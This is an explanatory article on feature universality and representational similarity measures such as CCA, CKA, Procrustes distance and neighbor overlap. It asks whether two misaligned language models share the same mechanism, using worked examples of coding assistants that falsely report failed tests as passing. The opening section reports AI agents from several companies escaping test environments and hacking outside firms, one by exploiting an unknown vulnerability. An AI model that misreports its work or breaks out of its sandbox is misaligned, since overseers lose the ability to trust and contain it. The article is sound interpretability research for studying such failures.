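# Feature universality and representational similarity as evidence that two models misbehave the same way

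## The question and the terms it needs

Feature universality is the claim that different neural networks, trained separately, develop the same internal parts. Representational similarity measures how alike two networks' internal activity is when both receive the same inputs. Both ideas come from basic research on networks and brains, and AI safety researchers have found a practical use for them. Suppose a team has worked out why one language model shows a misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that its developers did not intend and would object to, such as giving false reports about its own work. A second model, larger or from another company, behaves the same way. The team would like to know whether the internal reason is also the same, because otherwise it can't expect the diagnosis and any remedy to apply to the second model.

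In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, discusses the case alongside similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini agent had hacked three companies during testing in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* (2026). These reports do not establish a common mechanism inside the models, and much of the similarity has an external cause. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, links the Meta case, the three Anthropic cases and one of OpenAI's to a single testing firm, Irregular, whose tests mistakenly allowed internet access. Anthropic's models had instructions to attack simulated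 targets and treated real ones as part of the exercise. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes the Gemini cases to a testing partner's misconfiguration. Even the outward behavior varied. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) describes another OpenAI case, in which an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

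### Representations, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A representation is the set of activations that a model produces at one layer for a set of inputs, written as a matrix with one row per input. For example, if a model's tenth layer has 4,096 units, its activations at the last word of each of 1,000 sentences form a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. A smaller model given the same sentences produces a matrix with the same number of rows but fewer columns. The columns of the two matrices do not correspond, so the representations cannot be compared by subtracting one matrix from the other.

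Most current language models are transformers, whose layers all read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), a blog post that follows Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), explains that each attention head (a component that carries information from one word's position to another's) and each MLP neuron (a unit that works on one position at a time) adds its own term to the stream. If the stream enters a layer as x, it leaves as x plus the sum of that layer's terms. For example, after the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early layer may have added the information that the subject is plural, and a much later layer can use it to make "are" more likely than "is".

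A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. With three units, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) assigns to the activations (2, 1, 5) the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The third unit doesn't contribute because its weight is 0. Researchers look for features in these directions. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, proposed that features correspond to directions, and sometimes to single neurons. A model can represent a feature without using it. For example, it can represent the fact that a text is in French in every layer while it solves an arithmetic problem that does not depend on the language. The word "mechanism" refers only to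 the internal computation that causes a behavior.

Features often outnumber units. A layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it may represent many more than n features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) and most of the field call this superposition. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a unit that detects cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together.

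*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies a small network that passes an input x through a layer with fewer units than there are features, h = Wx, and tries to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the feature vectors can stay at right angles as long as there are no more represented features than units, and that beyond that point they have to overlap. The toy networks often arrange the vectors in regular shapes, such as pentagons. In a pentagon, two units represent five features as vectors of length one, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, the five readouts before the correction b are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Setting b to −0.31 and applying the ReLU removes everything except feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are active together, their vectors partly cancel. After the same correction and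 ReLU, both of their outputs are zero, and the only positive output belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The arrangement is therefore useful when few features are active at once, and the toy networks did represent more features as the inputs became sparser. The overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes them growing as more features share the space.

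For anyone who compares two models, superposition means that the single neuron is often the wrong thing to compare. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and a second network has no reason to bundle the same three. Researchers try to undo the bundling with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that they train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

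x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

A latent is one entry in the dictionary, with its direction d and its strength f. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. A dictionary for a layer of 4,096 units might hold 65,000 latents, of which perhaps fifty are active on a given word. Researchers usually name a latent after the texts on which it is active, but the name can be misleading. A latent labeled "apology" may be active only on apologies in business letters, while a second latent covers the rest, so one feature has two latents.

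### Five claims about two misaligned models

To study a misaligned behavior under controlled conditions, researchers build a misaligned model organism, a model that they deliberately train to show the behavior. For example, they might fine-tune a coding assistant (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it reports that software tests passed when they failed. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers judge an animal model of a disease partly by whether the same biochemical pathway causes the disease in the animal and in patients. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, as when a model fine-tuned only on insecure code goes on to give harmful advice about money or health.

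Suppose two coding assistants, A and B, both say that tests passed when they did not. "They misbehave the same way" could mean any of five things, ranging from weak to strong.

1. The models behave alike. A and B give false reports at similar rates and on similar tasks.
2. Both models carry the same information. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, can tell from the inside of either model whether the tests failed.
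3. The models have similar geometry. Inputs whose activations lie close together in A also lie close together in B, and a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two patterns of closeness, comes out high.
4. The models have matching features. A direction or latent in A becomes active on the same occasions as one in B, for instance just before a false report.
5. The matched parts cause the behavior in the same way. Suppressing the matched direction stops the false reports in both models, suppressing a random direction of equal size does not, and the parts act on the output through corresponding later steps.

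Only the last of these claims answers the team's question. A probe for test failure would work as well on an honest assistant as on A and B, because an honest assistant must also register that the tests failed in order to say so. Similar geometry may come almost entirely from what the two models represent about programming languages, file names and English grammar, while the false reports depend on a direction too small to affect the score. A matching feature may accompany the behavior without producing it. The claims are ordered by strength of evidence, but a later claim does not imply the earlier ones. Two models could share the small mechanism that produces the false reports and differ in most other respects, in which case their geometry would look dissimilar and the claim about causes would still be true.

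Neuroscientists, who compare brains with one another and with networks, face the same gaps. Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, separates scores for prediction from scores for geometry. If a regression can reconstruct one system's activity from another's, the second system carries the needed information. This can hold in one direction but not the other. A high geometric score means that the two systems organize the information in the same way. Williams argues that similarity scores matter only so far as they point to mechanisms, and he compares them with a finding about kidneys. In the 1960s scientists found that species with a thicker inner kidney region can produce more concentrated urine, and the correlation was valuable because it pointed to the mechanism by which kidneys concentrate urine.

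Similar geometry also does not guarantee similar behavior. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on "representational alignment", meaning agreement between two systems' internal representations, not good conduct. It reports that object-recognition models with better performance often agree less with human judgments of which objects are similar, and that closer agreement with humans does not always bring more human-like behavior. A study of two misaligned models should therefore count as evidence for none of the five claims stronger than those it tests, and a CKA score of 0.95 is evidence only of similar geometry.

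### Where the idea of universality comes from

Among the studies that later work still relies on, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was the first to try systematically to match the parts of separately trained deep networks. The researchers trained four image classifiers on the same data with the same architecture, a variant of AlexNet with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. Only the random starting values differed. The four networks reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent, and the question was whether they had done so with the same features.

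Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activations over a large set of validation images and computed the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit at the same layer of another. They then paired the units in two ways. One method matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner, and the other required one-to-one pairs. In the first layer, some units had partners with correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched had a best correlation of about 0.3. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17 percent in conv1, 37 percent in conv2, 63 percent in conv3, 92 percent in conv4 (roughly 350 of 384 units) and 75 percent in conv5. Pairing by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relations, gave much the same pairs.

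A unit without a partner need not be unique, because the other network may divide the same work among several units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting one unit took an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2, so in these layers small groups of units in the two networks represent much the same information. From conv3 on, the maps predicted poorly even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues left open whether the representations really differed there or the fitting had failed. They conjectured that some units have no partner because one network might use six units for human faces and another five, which leaves the sixth unmatched. They proposed studying networks of other architectures and sizes in future work.

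Five years later, Olah and colleagues turned the observation into a general thesis. *Zoom In* makes three claims, which it labels speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks; weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out recognizable computations; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The third claim, universality, goes well beyond Li and colleagues' result because it covers different architectures and the connections between features.

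The evidence for universality was much thinner than the evidence for the other two claims. Olah and colleagues had studied curve detectors closely within InceptionV1. Images optimized to excite these units contain curves, the units stop responding as a curve rotates away from the angle that excites them most, and a replacement with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. In other networks, they had observed curve detectors and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture. These networks included AlexNet, VGG19, a residual network, and models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet's objects. They called this cross-network evidence anecdotal. They suspected that universality was likely true but did not know whether these low-level features were typical.

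They also said that better evidence would require a researcher to characterize several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights between them in each model. Correlated activity is not enough, because a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would be active on many of the same pictures and still be different features. By that standard, Li and colleagues had found only correlated units, and nobody had yet rigorously compared whole circuits across networks.

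Olah and colleagues thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and consult it for every new network. If it was mostly false, they would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stopped changing every year. Universality might also hold in part, so that some findings transfer and researchers have to work out the rest again for each model. A team with a well-understood misaligned model organism needs to know which of these cases applies, and curve detectors are weak guidance because almost any network trained on natural images has a use for them. It is much less obvious that two language models which give false reports must produce them in the same way.

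## What the similarity measures compute and what they ignore

Li and colleagues matched single units, whereas most later work compares whole layers. These comparisons must ignore some differences between the layers, including at least the arbitrary order of the units, and the measures differ mainly in how much they ignore. An invariance is a change to a representation that does not affect the score.

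Three kinds of change to a model's activations matter here. A permutation reorders the units. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the cloud of activations, so each new unit is a mixture of old ones, but all distances and angles between inputs stay the same. An invertible linear map can also stretch the cloud in some directions and squeeze it in others, as long as it doesn't flatten any direction completely. Each kind includes the one before it, so a score that is invariant to all invertible linear maps ignores all three.

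### A four-input example

Let X and Y be the representations of the same n inputs in two models, with one row per input. Researchers usually first center each column by subtracting its average, so that a unit's typical level of activity does not affect the comparison.

An example with two units per model shows how the measures differ. Suppose that two coding assistants, X and Y, each receive two Python tasks and two JavaScript tasks, and that the software tests fail every time. The first unit represents the programming language. A positive value in the second makes the assistant falsely claim that the tests passed.

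| Input | X in case A | Y in case A | X in case B | Y in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Python) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| 2 (Python) | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) | (1, −0.1) | (1, −0.1) |
| 3 (JavaScript) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, −0.1) |
| 4 (JavaScript) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, −0.1) | (−1, 0.1) |

In case A, the second unit follows the same pattern in both models but is ten times smaller in Y. If Y's later layers give it a weight ten times as large, both assistants make false reports on inputs 1 and 3 through the same computation. In case B, the first units are identical, and the second units are equally small but follow unrelated patterns. X makes false reports on inputs 1 and 3, and Y on inputs 1 and 4. A measure suited to the team's question would give case A the higher score.

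### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions that two layers share.

1. Find one weighted sum of X's units and one weighted sum of Y's units whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁.
2. Find the next-best pair, with correlation ρ₂, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same model. Continue until the narrower layer has no directions left.
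3. Average the results: mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p, where p is the width of the narrower layer.

Software can find all the pairs at once. It replaces X with a matrix Q_X whose columns span the same space but have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and does the same for Y. The correlations are then the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, which are the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The replacement removes all differences in size between directions, which makes CCA invariant to every invertible linear map. Mean CCA in case A is therefore 1. In case B, the first pair correlates perfectly and the second not at all, because the entry-by-entry products of (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) add up to zero, so mean CCA is 0.5.

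Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced CCA as a way to compare deep networks and explained why it shouldn't be used alone. Suppose one layer has 50 directions and another has 200, of which 50 match the first layer's perfectly. CCA finds the same 50 perfect correlations whether the other 150 directions are noise or contain useful information. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore starts with a singular value decomposition, which ranks perpendicular directions in each layer by variance. It keeps the highest-variance directions, enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and applies CCA to those.

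SVCCA treats low variance as a sign of noise. Raghu and colleagues had some evidence that networks can do without most of their directions. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, they projected a layer of 512 units onto the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, and accuracy barely changed. But a behavior that occurs on one input in a thousand hardly affects average accuracy, so this result can't show that the network could do without the directions behind such a behavior.

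The 99 percent rule is also ambiguous, because variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, but Raghu and colleagues add up the unsquared values in their appendix. In case B, both models have singular values of 2 and 0.2. With squared values, the first direction accounts for 4/4.04, or 99.01 percent, so SVCCA drops the second direction and the score is 1. With the appendix's formula, the first direction accounts for 2/2.2, or 91 percent, so SVCCA keeps both directions and the score is 0.5.

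*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SVCCA as invariant to affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) and says that dropping the low-variance directions makes it more stable. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) states that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map does not change which directions SVCCA keeps. For example, multiplying the second column of both models in case B by 10, which is an invertible linear map, lowers the variance-based score from 1 to 0.5.

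Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, chose to weight the directions. They had compared networks during training with their final state and noticed that many of the correlations went on changing after accuracy had leveled off. The 100 directions that settled early stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept drifting, which suggested that the drifting ones were noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with

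PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₚρₚ

The weights α add up to 1. Each direction's weight is proportional to the sum of the absolute dot products between its values across the inputs and those of every unit in X, so a direction that accounts for more of X's activity counts for more. In case B the weights are in the ratio of 2 to 0.2, and PWCCA is 0.91. Because the weights come only from the first model, swapping the two models can change the score. Morcos and colleagues ran an artificial test with known shared and unshared directions. As they increased the share of noise, PWCCA stayed nearly constant, while mean CCA fell steeply and SVCCA came out in between.

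Morcos and colleagues then used PWCCA to compare five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five trained with a fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorize. All ten fitted their training data almost perfectly, and the five memorizing networks gave nearly identical outputs on the training images. In their later hidden layers, however, the memorizing networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on correct labels, which resembled one another much more. The memorizing networks' outputs also no longer agreed on new images. Morcos and colleagues concluded that each had memorized the data in its own way. Five networks with the same design and training data therefore behaved the same way on that data, apparently through different internal computations.

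### Why Kornblith and colleagues rejected invariance to every invertible linear map

Raghu and colleagues had accepted a good argument for ignoring invertible linear maps. If a layer passes its activations X through weights W, only the product XW affects what follows. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible A, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. In Case A, for example, the matrix A shrinks the second unit by a factor of ten, and the later weights compensate.

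Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless argued against the invariance, starting with a theorem. Suppose two layers each have at least as many units as there are inputs, and that in each layer no input's row is a weighted sum of the others. Then some invertible linear map turns one representation, X, into the other, Y. Extending X with rows perpendicular to the existing ones until it is square and invertible gives X′, and doing the same with Y gives Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ then satisfies XA = Y. Any similarity score that is unchanged by all such maps must therefore rate X and Y as identical. With 1,000 sentences and layers of 4,096 units, CCA would give a perfect score to a trained language model paired with a table of random numbers.

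Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the size of a direction matters because of how networks are trained. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so a direction's size affects what a network learns from it. When they trained two networks from different starting values, the two largest directions in each arranged the CIFAR-10 test images in much the same way. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these large directions and are useful in practice, for instance in style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another. A score that ignores size would not distinguish two networks that match only in their largest directions from two that match only in their smallest.

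"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" accepts invariance to orthogonal transformations, which preserve distances between inputs and include reordering the units, and to isotropic scaling, which multiplies the whole representation by one number. It rejects invariance to all invertible linear maps. Also allowing a separate multiplier for each unit would bring that invariance back, because every invertible linear map consists of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection.

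Both arguments are sound, but they don't settle the team's question. The theorem is a problem only when there are few inputs relative to units. The argument from training explains why size is evidence of how a network learned, but it is weaker once training is over. In case A, Y's later layers have already adapted to the small second unit, and its size doesn't affect what the assistant does.

### Centered kernel alignment

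Kornblith and colleagues' own proposal, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two models relate the inputs to one another.

1. Center the columns of X and Y.
2. For each model, compute the dot product of every pair of inputs. The results form two matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each with n rows and n columns. An entry is large and positive if the model gives the two inputs similar activations.
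3. Treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the lists.

The result equals

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖ ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the representations are the same up to rotation, reflection and overall scale, and a score of 0 means that no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y. This is linear CKA. Another version replaces the dot products with a Gaussian function of the distance between inputs, and a setting determines how much small distances count. Kornblith and colleagues found that the versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

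In case A, YᵀX has diagonal entries 4 and 0.4, so CKA is 16.16/22.63, or 0.71. In case B, its only nonzero entry is 4, so CKA is 16/16.0016, or 0.9999. CKA is therefore close to its maximum of 1 for the pair of assistants that disagree on half the tasks, and much lower for the pair that share a computation.

Kornblith and colleagues derived a formula that explains why. CKA and CCA both add up squared overlaps between the directions of X and those of Y. CCA counts all overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of both directions. In case B, the second direction has 1 percent of the variance of the first in both models, so the overlap between the second directions gets one ten-thousandth of the weight of the overlap between the first.

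Kornblith and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting values shared mostly high-variance directions, and far fewer directions than they had units. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, as many as CIFAR-10 has classes. A high CKA at that layer may mean little more than that both networks separate the ten classes.

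"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested whether CKA finds real correspondences between layers. The test used ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design, trained from different starting values. For each layer in one network, the highest-scoring layer in another network should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression, 11.1 for PWCCA, 9.9 for SVCCA and 1.4 for mean CCA. The output layer was excluded, so a random choice among the other nine would have been right about 11 percent of the time. Other cut-offs for SVCCA did not help.

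This result, which did much to recommend CKA, does not carry over to transformers. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten English-to-German translation models whose encoders had 12 sublayers, and every measure passed. After each sublayer's output was added to the residual stream, mean CCA identified the right sublayer 90.9 percent of the time, PWCCA 87.0, SVCCA 75.9, linear CKA 73.6 and linear regression 36.9. The best score, 98.1 percent, came from one setting of the Gaussian version of CKA. For language models, this test is no reason to prefer linear CKA to CCA. The test is also easy in one respect, because a measure can identify a layer's position from large shared directions alone, and the two models in case B share such directions.

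### Procrustes and shape distances

Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖_F, over all orthogonal matrices Q

No trial and error is necessary, because a singular value decomposition gives the best Q directly. The squared distance works out as ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖\*, where ‖ ‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. As *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, this distance depends on the overall scale of the activations. The angular version does not:

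θ(X, Y) = arccos( ‖YᵀX‖\* / (‖X‖_F · ‖Y‖_F) )

The fraction in the brackets is the Procrustes similarity. In case A it is 4.4/5.69, or 0.77, an angle of 39 degrees. In case B it is 4/4.04, or 0.99, an angle of 8 degrees. Procrustes similarity adds up singular values, while CKA adds up their squares, so low-variance directions count somewhat more in Procrustes similarity. The mismatch in case B lowers the score by about 1 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for CKA, but that would still be easy to overlook.

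*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) places this distance in a family of shape distances that includes a version of CCA. Williams and colleagues preferred the angle to the similarity because angles obey the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. One minus the similarity, a common substitute, sometimes violates it. They found violations for 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs in a database of image-classification networks, and for 17 of 1,128 pairs in recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain.

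The triangle inequality would matter to a team that compares many models, because it limits how much two models can differ when both resemble a third. The limit is loose, however. Suppose a production model is 30 degrees from a model organism and 30 degrees from another model, a similarity of 0.87 in each case. The organism and the other model could still be 60 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.5.

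The family also has a setting, α, that controls how much a direction's size counts. At α = 1 the directions keep their sizes and the result is the angular Procrustes distance. At α = 0 all directions have the same size and the result is the arccosine of mean CCA. In case B the similarity is 0.99 at α = 1, 0.86 at α = 0.5 and 0.5 at α = 0. Reporting any one of these figures therefore involves a choice about how much small directions count, even if the researcher doesn't state it.

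Scores that allow more flexible matching need more inputs to stabilize. In one of Williams and colleagues' comparisons of convolutional layers, the distance was still rising with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also warned that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely connected to the algorithm the network carries out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) found a firmer link between geometry and the information in a layer. A small Procrustes distance between suitably normalized representations limits how much the outputs of linear readouts can differ on average across many tasks. The readouts could still differ more on a single task, such as detecting one misaligned behavior.

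### Neighbor overlap

Neighbor overlap (mKNN) reduces each representation to lists of neighbors. For every input i, one finds the k other inputs whose activations are closest to it in X, which form the set N_X(i), and the k closest in Y, which form N_Y(i). The score is the average share that the two lists have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same nearest neighbors in both models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbors, not on the distances between them. Two models can therefore score 1 even if one model's representation space is bent relative to the other's or its clusters of inputs are farther apart.

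Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, adopted mKNN after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment between models, even those trained on the same kind of data. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it compares every pair of inputs, including those far apart. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), they used k = 10. As k approaches the total number of inputs, the neighbor lists come to include every input, and the score goes to 1 for any two models. Unrelated models also share some neighbors by chance. Researchers can account for this with null calibration, which compares the score with scores from shuffled inputs.

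In case A, every input has the same two nearest neighbors in both models, so the score at k = 2 is 1. The score at k = 1 depends on how ties are broken, because each input in X has two equally distant nearest neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines the measure with a fixed rule for such ties. In case B, every input has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the score at k = 1 is 1. At k = 2 it drops to 0.5, the minimum, since any two pairs drawn from three candidates share at least one member. For example, input 1 is nearest to input 2 in both models, but its second-nearest neighbor is input 3 in X (at a distance of 2.00, against 2.01 for input 4) and input 4 in Y. When the large directions leave two inputs almost equally distant, a very small direction decides which is nearer. So neighbor overlap can detect the difference in case B, but only when k and the inputs happen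 to be suitable.

### Models of different width

Models of different sizes usually have layers of different widths. CCA, CKA and mKNN can still compare these layers because CCA correlates values across inputs, CKA compares two n × n matrices whose size doesn't depend on the number of units, and mKNN compares lists of inputs. When Kornblith and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a residual network, only CKA revealed a sensible correspondence between the two networks' layers.

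The measures differ in how they treat directions that only the wider model has. Suppose Y in case A loses its second unit. Mean CCA is still 1, because Y has only one direction left and X has a perfect match for it. CKA and Procrustes similarity are both 0.71. Linear regression measures the fraction of one model's variance that the other can predict. X predicts all of Y's variance, but Y predicts only half of X's. Mean CCA would therefore be 1 even if a large model contained everything in a small one plus a mechanism for false reports that the small one lacks.

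Procrustes distance needs an extra step when two models differ in width, because an orthogonal matrix is square and can't map 4,096 units onto 2,048. Williams and colleagues suggest either adding columns of zeros to the narrower representation or reducing both to a common width with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of highest variance. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) pad with zeros in *Measuring the Measures*. Padding is harmless because zero columns add nothing to the norms in the formula. Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance* that the distance can also be defined for unequal widths without padding. PCA is riskier because it discards low-variance directions before the comparison. Reducing both models in case B to one dimension raises their Procrustes similarity from 0.99 to 1.

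Width also affects scores in another way. Morcos and colleagues, using PWCCA, and Kornblith and colleagues, using CKA, found that wide networks trained from different starting weights resemble one another more than narrow networks do. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network in the experiment. A modest score between a small and a large language model may therefore have nothing to do with how either misbehaves.

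### Behaviors carried by low-variance directions

Mean CCA scores case A clearly higher than case B, as the team would want, and so does mKNN at k = 2, though not at k = 1. PWCCA and linear regression also score case A higher, but their scores for case B, 0.91 and 0.99, would pass for strong similarity in most studies. CKA and Procrustes similarity score case B much higher, and variance-based SVCCA doesn't distinguish the two cases. These scores mislead because a direction's variance is separate from its effect on behavior. If the later layers multiply the second unit by 100, it changes their input by 10 in either direction, which can easily outweigh the first unit's contribution. None of the measures takes those later weights into account.

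Mean CCA does better here only because the example has two directions. In a layer of 4,096 directions, of which 4,095 match perfectly and one is unrelated, mean CCA would be 0.9998. It weights all directions equally, so the critical direction gets a weight of only 1/4,096, nearly as small as the weight CKA gives it.

A direction that is strongly but rarely active can also have low variance. Suppose a direction takes the value 10 just before a false report and 0 otherwise, and one input in a thousand leads to a false report. Its variance is then about 0.1. If the other directions in a 4,096-unit layer each have a variance of 1, this one accounts for roughly 0.002 percent of the total, even though it is by far the most active direction just before a false report. Two models could therefore have entirely different directions for false reports and still score very close to 1 on most measures.

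The opposite mistake is possible in Case A. The two assistants use the same two features in the same way and differ only in the scale of one unit, but their CKA of 0.71 could be mistaken for a substantial difference.

The table gives the scores for both cases, together with the changes that each measure ignores. For SVCCA it uses the variance-based cut-off.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score unaltered | Case A | Case B | Main blind spot |
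|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map of either model | 1 | 0.5 | The size of directions; extra directions in the wider model; meaningless when units outnumber inputs |
| SVCCA (99 percent) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale; other linear maps only if the kept directions stay the same | 1 | 1 | Everything below the cut-off |
| PWCCA | Overall scale; any invertible linear map of the second model | 1 | 0.91 | Directions that are small in the first model |
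| Linear regression (X from Y) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale; any invertible linear map of Y | 1 | 0.99 | Small directions in X; extra directions in Y |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.71 | 0.9999 | Small directions, which count by the product of their variances |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.77 | 0.99 | Small directions, though less severely than CKA |
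| mKNN | Anything that keeps each input's list of neighbors | 1 at k = 2; undecided at k = 1 | 1 at k = 1; 0.5 at k = 2 | Actual distances and the arrangement of distant inputs |

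## Theory on how behavior and internal geometry can come apart

In the four-input example, two assistants that made the same false reports had a CKA of only 0.71. CKA can even be close to 0 for two networks that give the same output for every possible input, and two networks with identical hidden activations can behave in opposite ways. Both cases can occur even in two-layer linear networks.

### Same outputs with different activations, and the reverse

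A two-layer linear network computes hidden activations h = W₁x from an input x, then an output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Gh but leaves every output the same, because W₂G⁻¹GW₁ = W₂W₁. The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps when comparing representations therefore applies to this network too.

CKA falls if G stretches some directions more than others. Suppose h has p uncorrelated directions of equal variance and G multiplies one of them by g. The CKA between the old and new activations is then

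(p − 1 + g²) / √(p(p − 1 + g⁴))

If a network's representation has 100 directions, stretching one tenfold lowers its CKA with the original to 0.20, and stretching one a hundredfold lowers the CKA to 0.10. The original and stretched networks still behave identically on every input.

Mean CCA is still 1 here, but it falls too if each network also has hidden units that are uncorrelated with the other's and have outgoing weights of zero. If the networks share 100 directions and each has 100 more from such units, mean CCA is 0.5, but the outputs are still the same.

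The reverse case keeps W₁ and changes only W₂. Suppose one hidden unit is positive when software tests have failed. An honest assistant gives this unit a weight of +1 on the output "the tests failed", and a dishonest one gives it −1. The two assistants have identical hidden activations, so every similarity measure is 1, yet one reports every failure and the other denies them all. Comparing a later layer might reveal the difference, but only if it is large enough there to affect the score.

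### When the task determines the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the pairs of W₁ and W₂ that minimize the squared error of a two-layer linear network on a given training set, and distinguished four families among them. Much of the freedom in choosing W₁ and W₂ comes from variation in the training inputs that has no bearing on the correct answer. The hidden layer can represent this variation in almost any way as long as W₂ gives it zero weight or cancels it out.

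| Family | What it minimizes besides the training error | Does the task determine the input-by-input similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | Yes |

Linear CKA compares these similarity matrices, so two minimum weight-norm networks that solve the same task have a CKA of 1 and differ at most by a rotation or reflection. The general and least-squares families allow almost any hidden representation. In a task that required a network to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. The two constrained families also have different similarity matrices from each other unless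 the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

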